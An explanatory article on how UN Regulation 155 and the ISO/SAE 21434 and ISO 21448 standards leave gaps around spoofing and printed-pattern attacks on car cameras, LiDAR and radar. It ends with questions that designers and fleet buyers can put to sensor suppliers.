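Any new type of car sold in the European Union must meet *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a set of cybersecurity rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The manufacturer must assess the risks for each type of vehicle and have a cybersecurity management system, which an authority must recertify at least every three years. The authority checks documents, tests a sample of the protections and must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not assessed every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle-security vendor VicOne, the rules have applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the rules.

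The list mostly concerns hacked servers, software updates and networks. Four entries come close to the attacks on cameras, LiDAR and radar:

| Entry in Annex 5 | Example it gives | Measure it prescribes | Fit with sensor attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Forged messages from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Verify that messages are authentic | Covers messages, and light or an echo carries no signature |
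| 16.3 | Interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" | Security controls on systems with remote access | Closest to spoofing and jamming, but the measure does not address them |
| 20.3 and 20.4 | Falsified driving data, such as mileage | Access control, perhaps comparing data from different sources | Recommends a cross-check, for a different problem |
| 32.1 | A magnet that tampers with a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Concerns physical access to the car |

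None of these entries names cameras, LiDAR, radar or altered road signs. Entry 16.3 is also ambiguous, because "short range wireless" may describe the sensors as well as the systems. A radar arguably qualifies either way, but a camera qualifies only if the phrase describes the systems alone. A printed pattern may also fall outside the regulation's definition of cybersecurity, which is protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, because a camera that photographs a sticker accurately is working as it should.

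A general clause in UN R155 could still cover printed patterns. The manufacturer must consider the listed threats "as well as any other relevant risk", and must find another measure if a listed one does not suit a risk. An authority could therefore ask about adversarial patterns, but a manufacturer that judged them irrelevant would find some support in the text. Revisions so far have not closed this gap. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that a change to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing threats was adopted unanimously in June 2023, but the examples now in the text are messages between vehicles and from satellites. GlobalAutoRegs also lists an amendment proposed in May 2026 that would exempt certain equipment that connects to the vehicle only for power.

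ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard that manufacturers widely use to meet the regulation, is more flexible because it prescribes a method of analysis instead of a list of threats. Engineers identify what needs protecting, work out possible attack paths and rate how feasible each one is, usually by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. These factors are close to the columns of the second table above. A printed pattern would rate as fairly easy on most of them, but the method does not require engineers to consider it.

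Another standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges a situation. A fooled camera fits that description, but the standard addresses the limits of sensors and software, not deliberate attempts to exploit them. Neither of the two teams involved at a carmaker is therefore clearly responsible for printed patterns, and each may assume that the other has dealt with them.

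### What to ask of a sensor suite

A private buyer can usually learn from the owner's manual which sensors a car has, and whether it brakes for stationary vehicles at motorway speed. Designers and fleet buyers are in a position to ask for more:

- Can the LiDAR or the radar trigger braking when the camera detects nothing, and up to what speed? If the supplier says that the sensors are "fused", ask whether any detector runs without camera data.
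- What does the software assume about a part of the road from which no signal returns? "Free" is the wrong answer.
- How does the LiDAR perform in a measured removal attack, whatever protection its data sheet lists, and does the radar vary its sweeps?
- What backs up the camera on traffic lights, signs and lane markings? Ask how old the map is and what happens where it has no data.
- What does the car do when its sensors disagree for a second, and for ten? Ask how often this happens in ordinary traffic, because a supplier that cannot say has probably not measured it.
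- Does the sensor run only signed firmware, and can the car verify it?
- Does the risk assessment for Regulation 155 mention printed patterns, mirrors and spoofing by name, and which team is responsible for each?
- How many attacked runs did the tests include, at what distances and speeds, and did the attacker know about the defence? Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 300 to bring that down to 1%.
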